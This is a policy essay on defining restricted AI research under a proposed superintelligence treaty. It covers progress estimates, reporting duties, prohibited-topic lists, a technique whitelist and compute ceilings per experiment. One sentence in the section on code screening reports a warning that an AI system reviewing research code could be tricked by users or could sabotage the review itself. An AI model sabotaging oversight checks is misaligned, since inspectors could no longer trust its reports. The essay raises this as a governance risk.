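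The estimates come from very different methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to language models released between 2012 and 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale of capability and estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given level had fallen. For models from 2023 to 2025, Scher found the smallest training run that had reached each level of test performance by each date and fitted a line to the results. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho, who led the first two studies, gives a personal guess that includes post-training.

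| Source | What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Open recipes and data, up to 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated gain over an LSTM, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | None for the yearly rate |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
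| Epoch AI | Ho's guess for all training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | Catch-up, including post-training | 16 or 60, depending on the averaging | 2 to 200, around a guess of 20 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are 95 per cent intervals, some are 80 per cent intervals and the narrowest is one standard deviation. Even so, they give an authority very little to plan on. At 60 times a year, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^24 after about 13 months. At 16 times a year it would take 20 months, at 3 times a year a little over four years, and at 1.57 times a year about ten years.

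The high figures deserve some suspicion. Scher's results for individual levels of performance run from about 2 to nearly 30,000 times a year, and a critic commenting on his post took this to mean that the method is unreliable. The critic also argued that the results were skewed by two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had supposedly made up for weak methods with huge amounts of compute. Scher removed them and still got 16 or 44 times a year, and the critic withdrew that objection. Another doubt is that newer models may do better partly because developers have trained them for the tests. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Even so, the critic forecast that developers would match one DeepSeek model within a year using about a thirteenth of its training compute, which is not far from Scher's lower figure.

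The low and middle figures also have problems. Patel and Han used small models, in which some improvements may have little effect. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Whitfill argues that apparent progress over time in historical comparisons can reflect other differences between developers. For instance, the firms with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms. His first rough calculation suggests that such studies could overstate the rate of progress by a factor of nine. Since the rate is an exponent, dividing it by nine would turn an improvement of 3 times a year into about 1.13 times.

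This uncertainty affects the threshold as well as the cap. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.57 a year, a 1.5-fold gain equals nearly eleven months of ordinary progress, and an authority could reasonably treat it as a rare event. If efficiency improves by a factor of 60 a year, the same gain equals about five weeks of progress.

### Running the experiment to learn whether it was legal

Agreeing on a baseline, metric and scale would still not help the student with the optimizer. On a strict reading, she would already have done restricted research by the time she could measure its gain.

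Testing at small scale first helps only a little. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important method may look modest, or even harmful, until someone commits a lot of compute to it, and researchers sometimes recognise an idea's value only years after publication. Small tests can also make a method look better than it is. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. A pair of training runs near the cap would give better evidence, but few groups could afford them, and whoever ran them would also end up with a more capable model.

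A treaty could restrict only projects that a competent specialist would expect to exceed the threshold of 1.5. This would protect someone who found a large gain by accident while working on X-rays. But most attempts to improve training fail or help only slightly, so an honest specialist would rarely expect any particular project to pass the threshold. A frontier laboratory could therefore run hundreds of such projects, knowing that a few would probably pass it.

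A safe harbour would let researchers test any method in runs below a stated size, against a baseline the authority chose, without committing an offence, whatever they found. The student's project on eight chips would probably qualify, and she would know that before she began. But she would still find the optimizer, and once she published it, every developer could use it.

For that reason, a safe harbour would probably need to include a duty to report. If a comparison showed a gain above 1.5, the researcher would have to notify the authority within, say, two weeks and pause further work and publication until it decided whether to restrict the method. She would be punished for hiding or exploiting a result, but not for obtaining it. This seems the fairest version of the rule, because it penalizes her only for what she chooses to do once she knows the result.

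It would also give laboratories a reason not to measure gains, since they could avoid the duty by stopping a comparison early or by adopting a method that seemed to work without calculating its gain. The authority could require developers to keep records of their training runs and could repeat suspicious comparisons itself. It would then need its own compute and staff able to reproduce frontier work, and some of its decisions would still depend on chance. A method with a true gain of 1.4, measured with a standard error of 0.1, would come out above 1.5 about one time in six.

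Honest reporting would also create a security problem. Each report would have to describe its method in enough detail for the authority to test it. After a few years, the authority would hold an up-to-date collection of the most efficient ways to train an AI model, and any government or company trying to evade the cap would want to steal it.

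## Ideas whose importance was not seen at publication

A duty to report large gains works only if somebody recognises them, which would have been difficult for several methods used in today's language models when those methods were new. The November agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), so an official applying it would have to predict what a project might lead to.

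### What a reviewer could have seen

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) presented the transformer mainly as a system for translating text. Its results were hard to dismiss, since Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it matched the best earlier translation systems with 20 to 50 times less compute. But because those results concerned translation, an official applying a treaty limited to general-purpose AI would have had to guess that the same design would later run chatbots and write software. Small experiments might have misled the official, since older LSTM networks were more efficient at small scale in research that Sanderson and colleagues cite.

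The importance of mixture of experts took much longer to become clear. The 1991 version divided a vowel-recognition task among several small networks, each of which learned part of it. Researchers revived the idea for large networks in 2017, but it came into wide use only after engineers worked out how to spread the experts across many chips. A later version, the Switch Transformer, trained about seven times faster than an ordinary transformer that used the same number of operations per token. An official could have recognised the idea's importance in 1991 only by foreseeing both the transformer and data centres full of parallel chips.

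Multi-query attention, published in 2019, reduces the intermediate results a transformer stores for earlier tokens. Normally each of the network's attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel, keeps its own set of these results, but with this method the heads share one set. In the original translation tests, training took 13.0 microseconds per token instead of 13.2, and the predictions were slightly worse. But the part of the model that writes the output needed only 3.8 microseconds per token instead of 46. Anyone measuring only training compute would have missed this speedup. Developers were slow to adopt the method, though Google's PaLM and several other large models later used it.

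The reinforcement learning method GRPO (group relative policy optimization) first appeared in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average, so the developer does not need a second model to judge each attempt. DeepSeek later used GRPO to train R1, its general reasoning model. A reviewer in 2024 would probably have recognised this as capability research, since the paper was openly about improving language models, but would have found it harder to tell how far the benefit extended beyond mathematics.

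The reason an idea is hard to judge affects what a treaty can do about it. A compute cap only partly protects against gains that appear at large scale. Sanderson and colleagues place the greatest benefits of mixture of experts in training runs above 10^23 FLOP, and that threshold is only a tenth of the November treaty's cap.

If an idea needs something that isn't available yet, as mixture of experts needed suitable hardware, officials could reconsider it once that becomes available, but they would have to track an enormous number of unfinished ideas. A rule based on a project's stated purpose will miss ideas aimed at another problem, even if the reviewer is skilled, because researchers who developed such an idea for translation would have honestly said that translation was their purpose.

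Some important ideas were easier to spot. Layer normalisation appeared in 2016, and in the original tests an LSTM that used it needed about 60 per cent of the usual training steps. This gain of 1.67 means the method would have met the sample threshold of 1.5 in its first year, before the transformer existed.

All these examples are successes identified in hindsight, which makes the early signs seem clearer than they were. Nobody knows how many papers from 1991 or 2017 looked just as promising but led to no important later work. Better evidence comes from people who had to judge research before they knew how it would turn out.

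### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with 22 in common.

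Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers at the 2021 conference. The two committees disagreed on 23 per cent of them, compared with the 35 per cent expected from random choices. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public review scores to estimate disagreement at ICLR, another large conference, at 20 to 25 per cent for 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the method underestimated disagreement in Huang's main test of it against the 2021 experiment.

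The 2021 committees had particular trouble agreeing on the best papers. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. This is a bad sign for a treaty that restricts only exceptional advances, since its officials would also be looking for a few outstanding cases among thousands.

Conference committees judge the quality of a paper, though, and a good paper need not make AI more capable. The 2014 reviewers also judged whether a paper might have a major impact, which is closer to the treaty's question. The correlation between the two committees' answers was 0.27, where 1 means perfect agreement. Among accepted papers, the correlation between these answers and later citations was 0.16, while the ordinary quality score had no detectable relationship with citations. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted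 ones.

Citations measure influence only roughly, and capability less well. The accepted papers were also a hard test of the reviewers' scores, because reviewers had already removed most of the weak papers. Among rejected papers, quality scores correlated with later citations at 0.22, and Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at recognising poor papers than good ones. An authority might therefore do reasonably well at clearing unimportant projects but still miss an advance as important as the transformer.

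The 2021 reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, which is perhaps the closest thing in these experiments to flagging restricted research. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with 3 in common. Random flagging would have given an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the reviewers shared some idea of what to look for, but each committee left most of the other's flagged papers unflagged. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers they should flag, which clearer wording might reduce.

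### Predicting which idea will work

Officials who review a project before it starts would have less information than conference reviewers, who can read the results. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compared experts' ratings of research ideas before and after researchers had tested them. Before seeing results, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. According to the scores given in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the average effectiveness rating of AI-written ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13 after testing, which put it below the rating of human ideas, which barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78.

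*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested foresight more directly by showing 25 researchers pairs of ideas with the same goal and asking which idea in each pair had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five people with a background in the topic judged each pair, and the majority was right on 22 of 45 pairs, about as often as if they had guessed. Individual answers matched the majority 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 69 per cent expected if all five had guessed at random, so the experts did not agree much with each other either.

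Wen and colleagues then trained a language model on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search older papers. It got 29 of the same 45 pairs right, only seven more than the experts, but it also scored 77 per cent on a larger set of 1,585 pairs. It scored 63.6 per cent on unpublished ideas, which it could not have read about.

This ability may not carry over well to unfamiliar subjects. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model that also scored 77 per cent on language-processing ideas. GPT-5, without special training for the task, scored 61 per cent. On newer comparisons from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, both scored about 46 per cent. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea in both orders, so random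 guessing would score 25 per cent. Both models therefore did better than chance, though probably not well enough to decide whether a project was legal.

An official would also have to explain a refusal. The version of Mule and colleagues' model that did best in the other fields often produced superficial reasons, such as that one idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. A researcher would find it hard to appeal against a decision justified that way.

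Predicting what an idea will make possible years later is much harder than choosing the better of two methods on named benchmarks. *FAME* (2026) found that leading language models could not reliably pick out papers that would later have a high impact. A specialised system that tracked how research topics were developing did better.

In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to predict citations. It gave high scores to only 10.2 per cent of influential papers that conferences had first rejected, though human reviewers had given high scores to even fewer, 1.8 per cent. The comparison is unfair to the reviewers, because their low scores were a large part of why these papers were rejected. The standard for influence was also modest. The main test used the 1,000 most-cited papers from this group, and the bottom hundred averaged only about six citations each.

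Tests on past papers can also overstate a model's foresight. *SciImpact* (2026) warns that a language model's training data may already include famous work. An official assessing a new proposal would not have that advantage.

### Missing a breakthrough or restricting a dead end

Important ideas are rare, so even a good reviewer would mostly restrict the wrong projects. Suppose an authority examines 10,000 projects a year, slightly more than the number of papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2021, and ten of them would greatly advance general capability. A reviewer who recognises eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others will restrict about 508 projects, 500 of them by mistake. A more cautious reviewer who wrongly flags only 1 per cent may recognise just five of the ten and will still restrict about 100 others. The evidence does not suggest that real reviewers could be this accurate.

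Missing one important method is a worse mistake than wrongly restricting one project, but the harm may take years to appear. Five years passed between the transformer paper and ChatGPT, which would have given an attentive authority time to respond. Wrongly restricted projects would suffer immediately, and there would be hundreds more of them each year.

The authority would also eventually find out if it had let an important method through, but it would not find out that a project it stopped was harmless, because nobody would finish the project. Officials who hear only about the methods they missed will probably restrict more and more research.

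### Deciding again later

The definition in the draft in *If Anyone Builds It* can change, so the authority need not be right the first time. Officials could wait until a method had shown what it could do and restrict it then. It would be unfair to punish anyone for work that was legal at the time.

Under American law, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, whoever discovers it and however useful it is, so no one has to predict which discoveries will matter. Whether this "born secret" rule is constitutional remains unsettled. The Supreme Court might have decided the question in 1979, when *The Progressive* planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped its case. A similar rule for machine learning would have to cover much of the field to include the vowel-recognition networks of 1991.

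A method would be easier to judge when somebody wants to use it at scale. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips and check that every method is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. By then the developer usually has some evidence that the method works, which inspectors can also examine. Inspectors could also test finished models for capability gains that known methods do not explain. This might reveal an idea everyone had overlooked, although Scher warns that such tests can only show where to investigate further. Neither check would catch a secret project that used its own chips.

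Under Miotti's proposal to revise the compute limits regularly, officials would not need to identify the important papers. However, a lower limit also binds developers who never used the new methods.

*Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It would require each country to set up a secure system for "reporting and containment" of accidental discoveries. A student who found that her optimizer halved training compute could use this system, because she could measure the gain herself. The system would not have caught mixture of experts, because its inventors had no reason to think they had anything to report. The article also provides for penalties without promising to spare those who come forward, so a researcher who was unsure about a result might not report it. Biologists who get unexpectedly dangerous results face a similar choice.

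Scher also suggests that organisations likely to come close to restricted research should submit their plans in advance. He expects this mainly to prevent accidental violations and make it harder for deliberate violators to plead ignorance, and he admits that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. If an idea became important years later, the plans would still help the authority tell whether the researchers had been surprised by the result or had disguised their aim. But the duty would apply only to organisations and researchers that the authority already considered high-risk. A small university group working on vowels would probably not be among them, and extending the duty to every such group would leave officials with thousands of plans to read.

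## Lists of prohibited topics and approved methods

A list-based definition doesn't require anyone to measure a gain or predict where an idea will lead. A researcher can read the list before starting work. The student with eight rented chips would look for the word "optimizers". If she found it, she would know that she needed permission or another project, however much compute her method would save. Governments already use lists this way to control exports.

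The drawback is that a list stops the many ideas that would have failed along with the few that would have worked.

### Methods used to create frontier models

The November agreement by Scher and colleagues includes such a list in its definition of "methods used to create frontier models". The term covers architectures, optimizers, tokenizer methods (ways of splitting text into tokens), data curation, data generation, parallelism strategies (ways of dividing a training run among chips) and training algorithms, such as those for reinforcement learning. It includes post-training but excludes methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting.

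A machine learning researcher would recognise all of these headings. They are broader than the term suggests, because the definition refers to methods used in "AI development" and does not mention the frontier. An optimizer used only for small image classifiers would therefore count.

The agreement's research article, Article VIII, does not use the defined term. It restricts improvements in "methods for training general-purpose AI systems" and does not refer back to the definition. The corresponding article in If Anyone Builds It does use the term, so the definition in the November agreement is probably left over from earlier wording.

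The mismatch could matter if, for example, a company found a better way to remove junk from its training text. Data curation is on the list, but the company's lawyer could argue that cleaning text is not a method for training, and that the drafters would have used the defined term if they had wanted the list to apply. The authority would reply that the definition shows what the drafters meant by "methods". The drafters could settle the argument by putting the defined term back into Article VIII.

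### A list of approved techniques

The agreement's AI Technique Whitelist instead names permitted methods, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only those. Before starting such a run, the developer must show the technical body all the training code and data and estimate the total FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be physically present to check the code against the whitelist, and either side can refuse approval.

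The drafters estimate that 16 H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so eight would take about two weeks. The student would probably never pass the threshold in a single run, and the whitelist would not affect her. Article VIII could still affect her, because it restricts research at any scale.

The two kinds of list are likely to lead to different outcomes when it is unclear whether they cover a method. Under a list of prohibited topics, the authority has to argue that the method is covered, while under a whitelist the developer has to wait until the technical body decides.

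A whitelist also reveals less to people trying to evade the rules. If a group found a training method with a sevenfold gain and the authority added it by name to a public list of prohibited methods, evaders would learn from the list what to try. A list of approved older methods contains no such hints. Prohibiting broad categories such as "optimizers" also avoids giving hints, but it restricts far more research.

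### New methods, new combinations and new settings

A broad heading covers a new optimizer from the day somebody invents it. The whitelist excludes the optimizer from larger runs until the technical body approves it, presumably on evidence that it adds little capability. Producing that evidence requires research, and if Article VIII prohibits that research, the optimizer may never qualify, even if it is harmless.

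A team might instead combine an approved optimizer and an approved network design that nobody has used together. The whitelist applies to techniques, so the combination passes that check, although an inspector could still refuse the run for another reason. Patel and Han's 3.7-fold gain from better recipes is a rough guide to how much such combinations could help, but recombining whitelisted methods would probably give less, because some of that gain came from techniques that were new at the time. Under a list of prohibited topics, the same team could be doing restricted research without inventing anything, because comparing combinations is research on optimizers and architectures.

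A prohibition on research into "training methods" could, read literally, cover changing the size of the optimizer's steps, which is part of almost every machine learning project and seems too trivial to regulate. A whitelist that names AdamW presumably permits any step size, and the technical body can approve in advance a set of small modifications for a developer to make during a run.

But changing settings can matter a great deal. A whitelist of techniques would have allowed the Chinchilla rebalancing, despite its estimated gain of 3.7, because it introduced no new technique. The technical body could add a permitted range for each setting, but the best settings vary with model size, so the ranges would have to be wide, and developers could still find improvements within them.

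### One optimizer, three papers

Even a clear heading helps only if officials can tell which projects belong under it. Suppose the student has found her optimizer and could present it in any of three papers.

One paper, on numerical analysis, describes a faster way to minimise a function when each measurement of the slope contains random error. It gives test results on standard mathematical problems and a proof that the method converges, but does not mention neural networks. Another, on medical imaging, shows that a network for outlining tumours trains in half the usual time. The last, on energy, reports that the method halves the electricity needed to train a small model.

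All three papers contain the same update rule, perhaps twenty lines of code, and a developer who read any of them could use it to train a language model. An official who sorted projects by title might not send the mathematics paper for review, and might approve the imaging paper as medical research and praise the energy paper. The energy paper should be the easiest to recognise as capability research, since its method saves electricity by reducing the number of operations. The mathematics paper is the hardest, because mathematicians were inventing ways to minimise functions long before language models existed, and many still do so with no interest in AI.

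These descriptions can be honest. A hospital researcher who only wanted to outline tumours faster could find the same optimizer and write the same imaging paper. The effect on the compute cap would be the same, so a rule that allowed her paper because she was sincere would still allow the method to be published.

Redescription would also weaken the advance registration of research plans that Scher proposes. The student could register a truthful plan for a project in numerical analysis, and the official could classify it correctly on the information given. Researchers would soon learn which descriptions caused trouble, and those who now advertise how widely a method applies would start to play it down.

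### The exemption for applied research

The November agreement exempts applied work, which creates an incentive for this kind of relabelling. Research on specific applications is unrestricted if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward ASI levels". A later paragraph permits and encourages application-specific research on the same condition, but without the words "toward ASI levels". A medical project that made language models slightly better at reasoning might therefore be exempt under the first paragraph but not encouraged under the second. Neither paragraph explains how to measure general cognitive capability.

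The agreement lists drug discovery among the permitted fields. This exemption is sensible for a finished model that predicts a protein's shape, since the model can't write an essay or plan a cyberattack. It is risky if officials also apply it to every method the team invents while building the model. Some protein models learn by predicting missing amino acids, much as language models learn by predicting words, so an improvement to the training method might work for both.

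Theorem proving is harder to classify. A model trained to write computer-checkable proofs has a narrow output, and the agreement lists "scientific discovery" as an example of an exempt application. However, exempting mathematics as an application would also have exempted GRPO, a training method that DeepSeek later used for R1.

The case for exempting coding models is the weakest, even though they have many ordinary customers. Writing software is a large part of AI research, so a model that could only write code might still speed up the search for better training methods. Scher suggests that an agreement could limit code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research ability. For a model trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, the limit would be 120 billion tokens of code. A specialised coding model would exceed the data limit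 however narrow its abilities were, because most of its data would be code. The test scores would be weaker evidence than the data limit because, as Scher acknowledges, nobody can currently establish an upper bound on what a model can do.

The agreement also lets the technical body exempt training runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and these exemptions can allow runs larger than the 10^24 FLOP cap. A company would therefore have a strong reason to label a general model as medical. This would be harder to hide than relabelling a paper, because the authority oversees runs of this size and could see that the training data was mostly novels and computer code, while the exemption for applied research includes no such inspection.

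### Catch-all clauses, purpose tests and code

A drafter can add a catch-all clause to cover what the list misses. The definition of "methods used to create frontier models" has one, since its list "includes but is not limited to" the named headings and ends with "other training methods". Article VIII of the November agreement also introduces its categories with "includes", so work outside them can still be restricted if it would materially advance toward superintelligence. The book's treaty covers only research that meets one of its listed conditions, though these are very broad.

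A catch-all would let the authority act against the numerical analysis paper, but researchers could no longer conclude that a topic missing from the list was permitted, which is the main advantage of having a list. The mathematician would have to consider whether her work might someday help to train a superintelligence, a prediction that expert reviewers struggle to make. Scher and colleagues hope for negligible collateral damage outside AI, even if the restriction has to be "somewhat broad within AI". A catch-all makes that harder, because useful mathematics often comes from outside the field. The clause would be fairer if it applied only after the authority had told a researcher in writing that her project was covered. She could rely on the published list until then, though she might publish before the notice arrived.

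Purpose tests would protect the mathematician better, since the authority would have to show that she meant to improve general-purpose AI. They would also protect anyone who avoided putting that aim in writing. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) gave the example of somebody who has left an AI company and says that their new startup builds only permitted products. He suggested that inspectors could interview such people, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations, but he described verifying the research ban as one of the plan's weak points.

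The November agreement presumes that unauthorised development that breaks its limits on training is aimed at creating superintelligence, so intent does not have to be proved. This works reasonably well for training runs because few people would exceed 10^22 FLOP by accident. The same presumption would be much harsher for research. A hospital team whose optimizer also worked on language models would have to prove that it never had language models in mind.

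Article VIII restricts some methods based on their design or consequences rather than their subject. It covers training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute limits, and distributed training only if it would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Hospitals that jointly train a diagnostic model would probably be safe under this wording, though not under the book's treaty. But the authority would have to establish what a method could enable, so researchers would be less sure what is restricted than they would be with a plain list.

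Classifying projects by their code would handle the student's three papers more directly, because the update rule is the same in each. Scher proposes that AI systems screen all the code at high-risk organisations and report only possible violations to inspectors. He warns that somebody would have to check every time that the system had reviewed the right code, and that users might trick the system or the system might sabotage the review. Mathematics departments and hospitals would also have to submit their code, although they would not normally count as high-risk.

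The reviewer would need a way to recognise the same method when it was written differently. For an optimizer, the reviewer could feed two programs the same sequence of gradients and compare how far each moved the parameters. Identical movements would show that the programs behaved alike on that test. But a researcher could change one constant slightly, so that the movements differed while the compute savings stayed the same. The reviewer would then have to decide how similar the movements must be to count as the same method, and might end up measuring gains after all.

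Code review is more promising for large runs in monitored data centres, because inspectors there would compare the code with the whitelist, whatever the original paper's topic. Relabelling would therefore not get a method approved for a large run, even if it helped get the method published. Code review would still miss runs below 10^22 FLOP and runs on unmonitored chips.

The simplest list to enforce would have a single entry, all new training. Scher points out that automated classifiers would then only have to distinguish training from inference, perhaps from patterns in power use and memory traffic. No one would need to read any code. But a hospital could not train an X-ray model either.

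### How a list goes out of date

Any list of methods reflects how people build AI at the time of writing. Tokenizer methods have a heading because current language models read tokens. If developers switched to models that read raw characters, that heading would restrict almost nothing, and the techniques that replaced tokenizers might have no heading. Excluding prompting could also cause problems. Scher and colleagues warn that a new prompting method could make an old model do much better on a critical test, and they expect the technical body to watch for this, but their definition leaves such methods out.

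Restrictions also give researchers a reason to move to topics the list omits. The drafters worry that an agreement limited to machine learning would encourage work on other kinds of AI. Their examples include connectomics, which maps the connections between neurons in a brain, fast genetic algorithms, which improve a solution through repeated variation and selection, and good old-fashioned AI (GOFAI), which relies on explicit rules and logic. An authority could prohibit any of these, but a ban on connectomics would also stop neuroscientists who map a fly's brain to study how it flies.

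The whitelist offers little protection against such a shift. It applies only to training runs, which the agreement defines as processes that optimise an AI's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. That definition covers a genetic algorithm that searches for network weights, but not a program of handwritten logical rules, which has no weights to train. The drafters also expect other paradigms to need much less compute than deep learning, so a system that involved training might still stay below 10^22 FLOP.

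The obvious remedy is to revise the lists periodically. MIRI has the technical body update key standards as the field changes, and the body can test newly trained models to see whether the research definitions need revising. However, Article VIII refers the body to Article III for how to change the research categories, and Article III's ordinary power to propose changes names six other articles but not Article VIII. Article III mentions research boundaries only in its thirty-day emergency power. This gap is probably an oversight, but a government that opposed a change could exploit it.

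The emergency power provision does not mention the whitelist. If an approved technique proved dangerous at larger scale, the technical body could pause the affected runs when monitoring showed worrying capabilities, but removing the technique from the list might take longer.

The agreement also requires a review conference every three years, and the drafters concede that this interval may be too long. At the rate of progress they cite, efficiency would improve 27-fold between conferences. More frequent revision would keep the list closer to current methods but make it less useful for planning, because a doctoral student who chose a permitted topic in her first year might have to drop it before she finished.

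## Ceilings on the compute of each experiment

A scale-based definition needs no list of methods, because it allows any research below its compute ceiling, whatever the topic, purpose or result. The student could work on optimizers, tokenizers or something nobody has named yet. Which of her three papers she wrote would not matter to an official.

She could also tell beforehand whether she was under the ceiling. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^8 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP. An inspector could check that figure afterwards from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without reading any code. Calling the model medical wouldn't help her, because compute used to train a medical model counts the same as compute used to train a chatbot.

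Most of the published evidence suggests that much of the research that matters needs less compute than the ceiling allows.

### Per run, per month or per chip

The simplest ceiling applies to each training run. The November agreement by Scher and colleagues has suitable figures, but they limit only training, while Article VIII covers research at every scale. A drafter who wanted a purely scale-based rule could keep the figures and delete Article VIII.

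Under the agreement, a developer must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP and get approval before starting it. The agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training has a lower limit because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are freely available, so a treaty cannot stop people from using them, but it can stop large modifications. The drafters chose 10^22 FLOP as the reporting threshold because models of that size have so far seemed harmless and hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

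These limits are strict compared with others. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and the four that give figures set their thresholds for prohibition between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's proposal, for example, regulates runs from 10^25 FLOP and prohibits those above 10^27 FLOP.

A budget limits the total compute an actor can use in a given period. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the example of 10^21 FLOP a month. If the student's eight chips were H100s, she would use up that month's budget in about a day and a half at the speed the November drafters assume. Cloud providers could allocate the budget, or the chips could count their own operations and stop at the limit. An actor is hard to define, however. A university with a hundred research groups could count as one actor or a hundred, and a company that used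 up its budget could found a subsidiary to get another.

A limit on hardware capacity restricts how many operations per second an actor can perform. The November agreement requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more memory than they have (1,280 gigabytes), to be in a declared facility, where inspectors monitor it. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, linked by a fast enough connection, or networked to work together, so three servers with eight H100s each in one building would exceed the limit.

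The student's eight chips would be exempt if she kept them in her office. But she rents them, and they are probably in a data centre with thousands of others, so inspectors would monitor the building even though her experiment needed no approval.

A limit on computing capacity also loosely limits the total compute used in a year, because each chip can perform only so many operations in that time. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, or about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, which is enough for about fifty runs at the reporting threshold.

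### What past innovations cost

Barnett, who also helped draft the November agreement, tried to find out how much research such ceilings would have stopped. He chose two leading open models whose developers had described their training in unusual detail: Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He listed 36 innovations in pre-training from the papers on these models and their direct predecessors. He included a method only if the developers had used it or cited it as the inspiration for something they used.

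For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. Some figures came from the researchers themselves. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips. For the transformer, the total was about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. This includes the models trained only to test the effect of changing a component.

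That is 1/250 of the November agreement's reporting threshold and 1/25,000 of its prohibition threshold. Sixteen H100s could do the same computation in about 42 minutes, and the eight P100s together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A rule with these thresholds would have allowed the development of the most important architecture in the field without requiring a report.

The transformer was among the innovations that needed less compute, but it was not an outlier. Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations would have remained possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A limit of eight H100s would also have left about half. Scher puts the halfway point at around 10^21 FLOP.

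The November agreement's lines are higher than that. According to the totals in Barnett's table, 24 of the 36 innovations used less than 10^22 FLOP, and all 36 used less than 10^24. One of the twelve above the reporting line, a change to how models encode token positions in long texts, exceeded it by only 1 per cent, far less than the likely error in such an estimate. Barnett could identify the hardware used for only 23 innovations, of which 13 fit within eight H100s and 15 within sixteen. Aguirre's regulation begins at a capacity of 10^18 operations per second, or about a thousand H100s, and all 23 would fit under that.

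| Innovation | Total compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimizer | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| Tensor parallelism | 7.0 × 10^22 | 65 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 1.05 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction | 3.85 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| ZeRO | Negligible | 51 |

These figures probably understate how much research a ceiling on each run would allow. Barnett's chart is meant to show which techniques researchers could still have discovered if regulators had limited training runs to a given size, but his figures are totals for whole papers. A paper's total of 3 × 10^22 FLOP might have come from thirty runs of 10^21 FLOP, each far below the reporting threshold.

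The count also gives every innovation the same weight. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gain they could explain to the transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing, which are at opposite ends of the table. A ceiling that stopped half of the innovations might therefore stop much more or much less than half of the progress. Barnett suggests measuring the gain from each innovation against its cost, which would estimate the lost progress better than counting papers.

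### Failures, follow-ups and rising costs

The study's most serious limitation is that it counts only the experiments in the published papers. Researchers also try many ideas that fail and run preliminary experiments that they never report, so Barnett treats his totals as a lower bound on the compute they used. But a team short of compute could probably have made the same innovations with less, so the totals are not a lower bound on the compute the innovations required.

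How much this omission matters depends on the kind of ceiling. Suppose a team tries twenty ideas for every one that works, and each attempt uses the same amount of compute. A ceiling on each run that allowed the successful attempt would also allow the failures. Under a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month, however, a project in the middle of Barnett's list would take twenty months instead of one. Twenty projects the size of the transformer paper would use only 8 × 10^20 FLOP, so the team could still finish them within a month.

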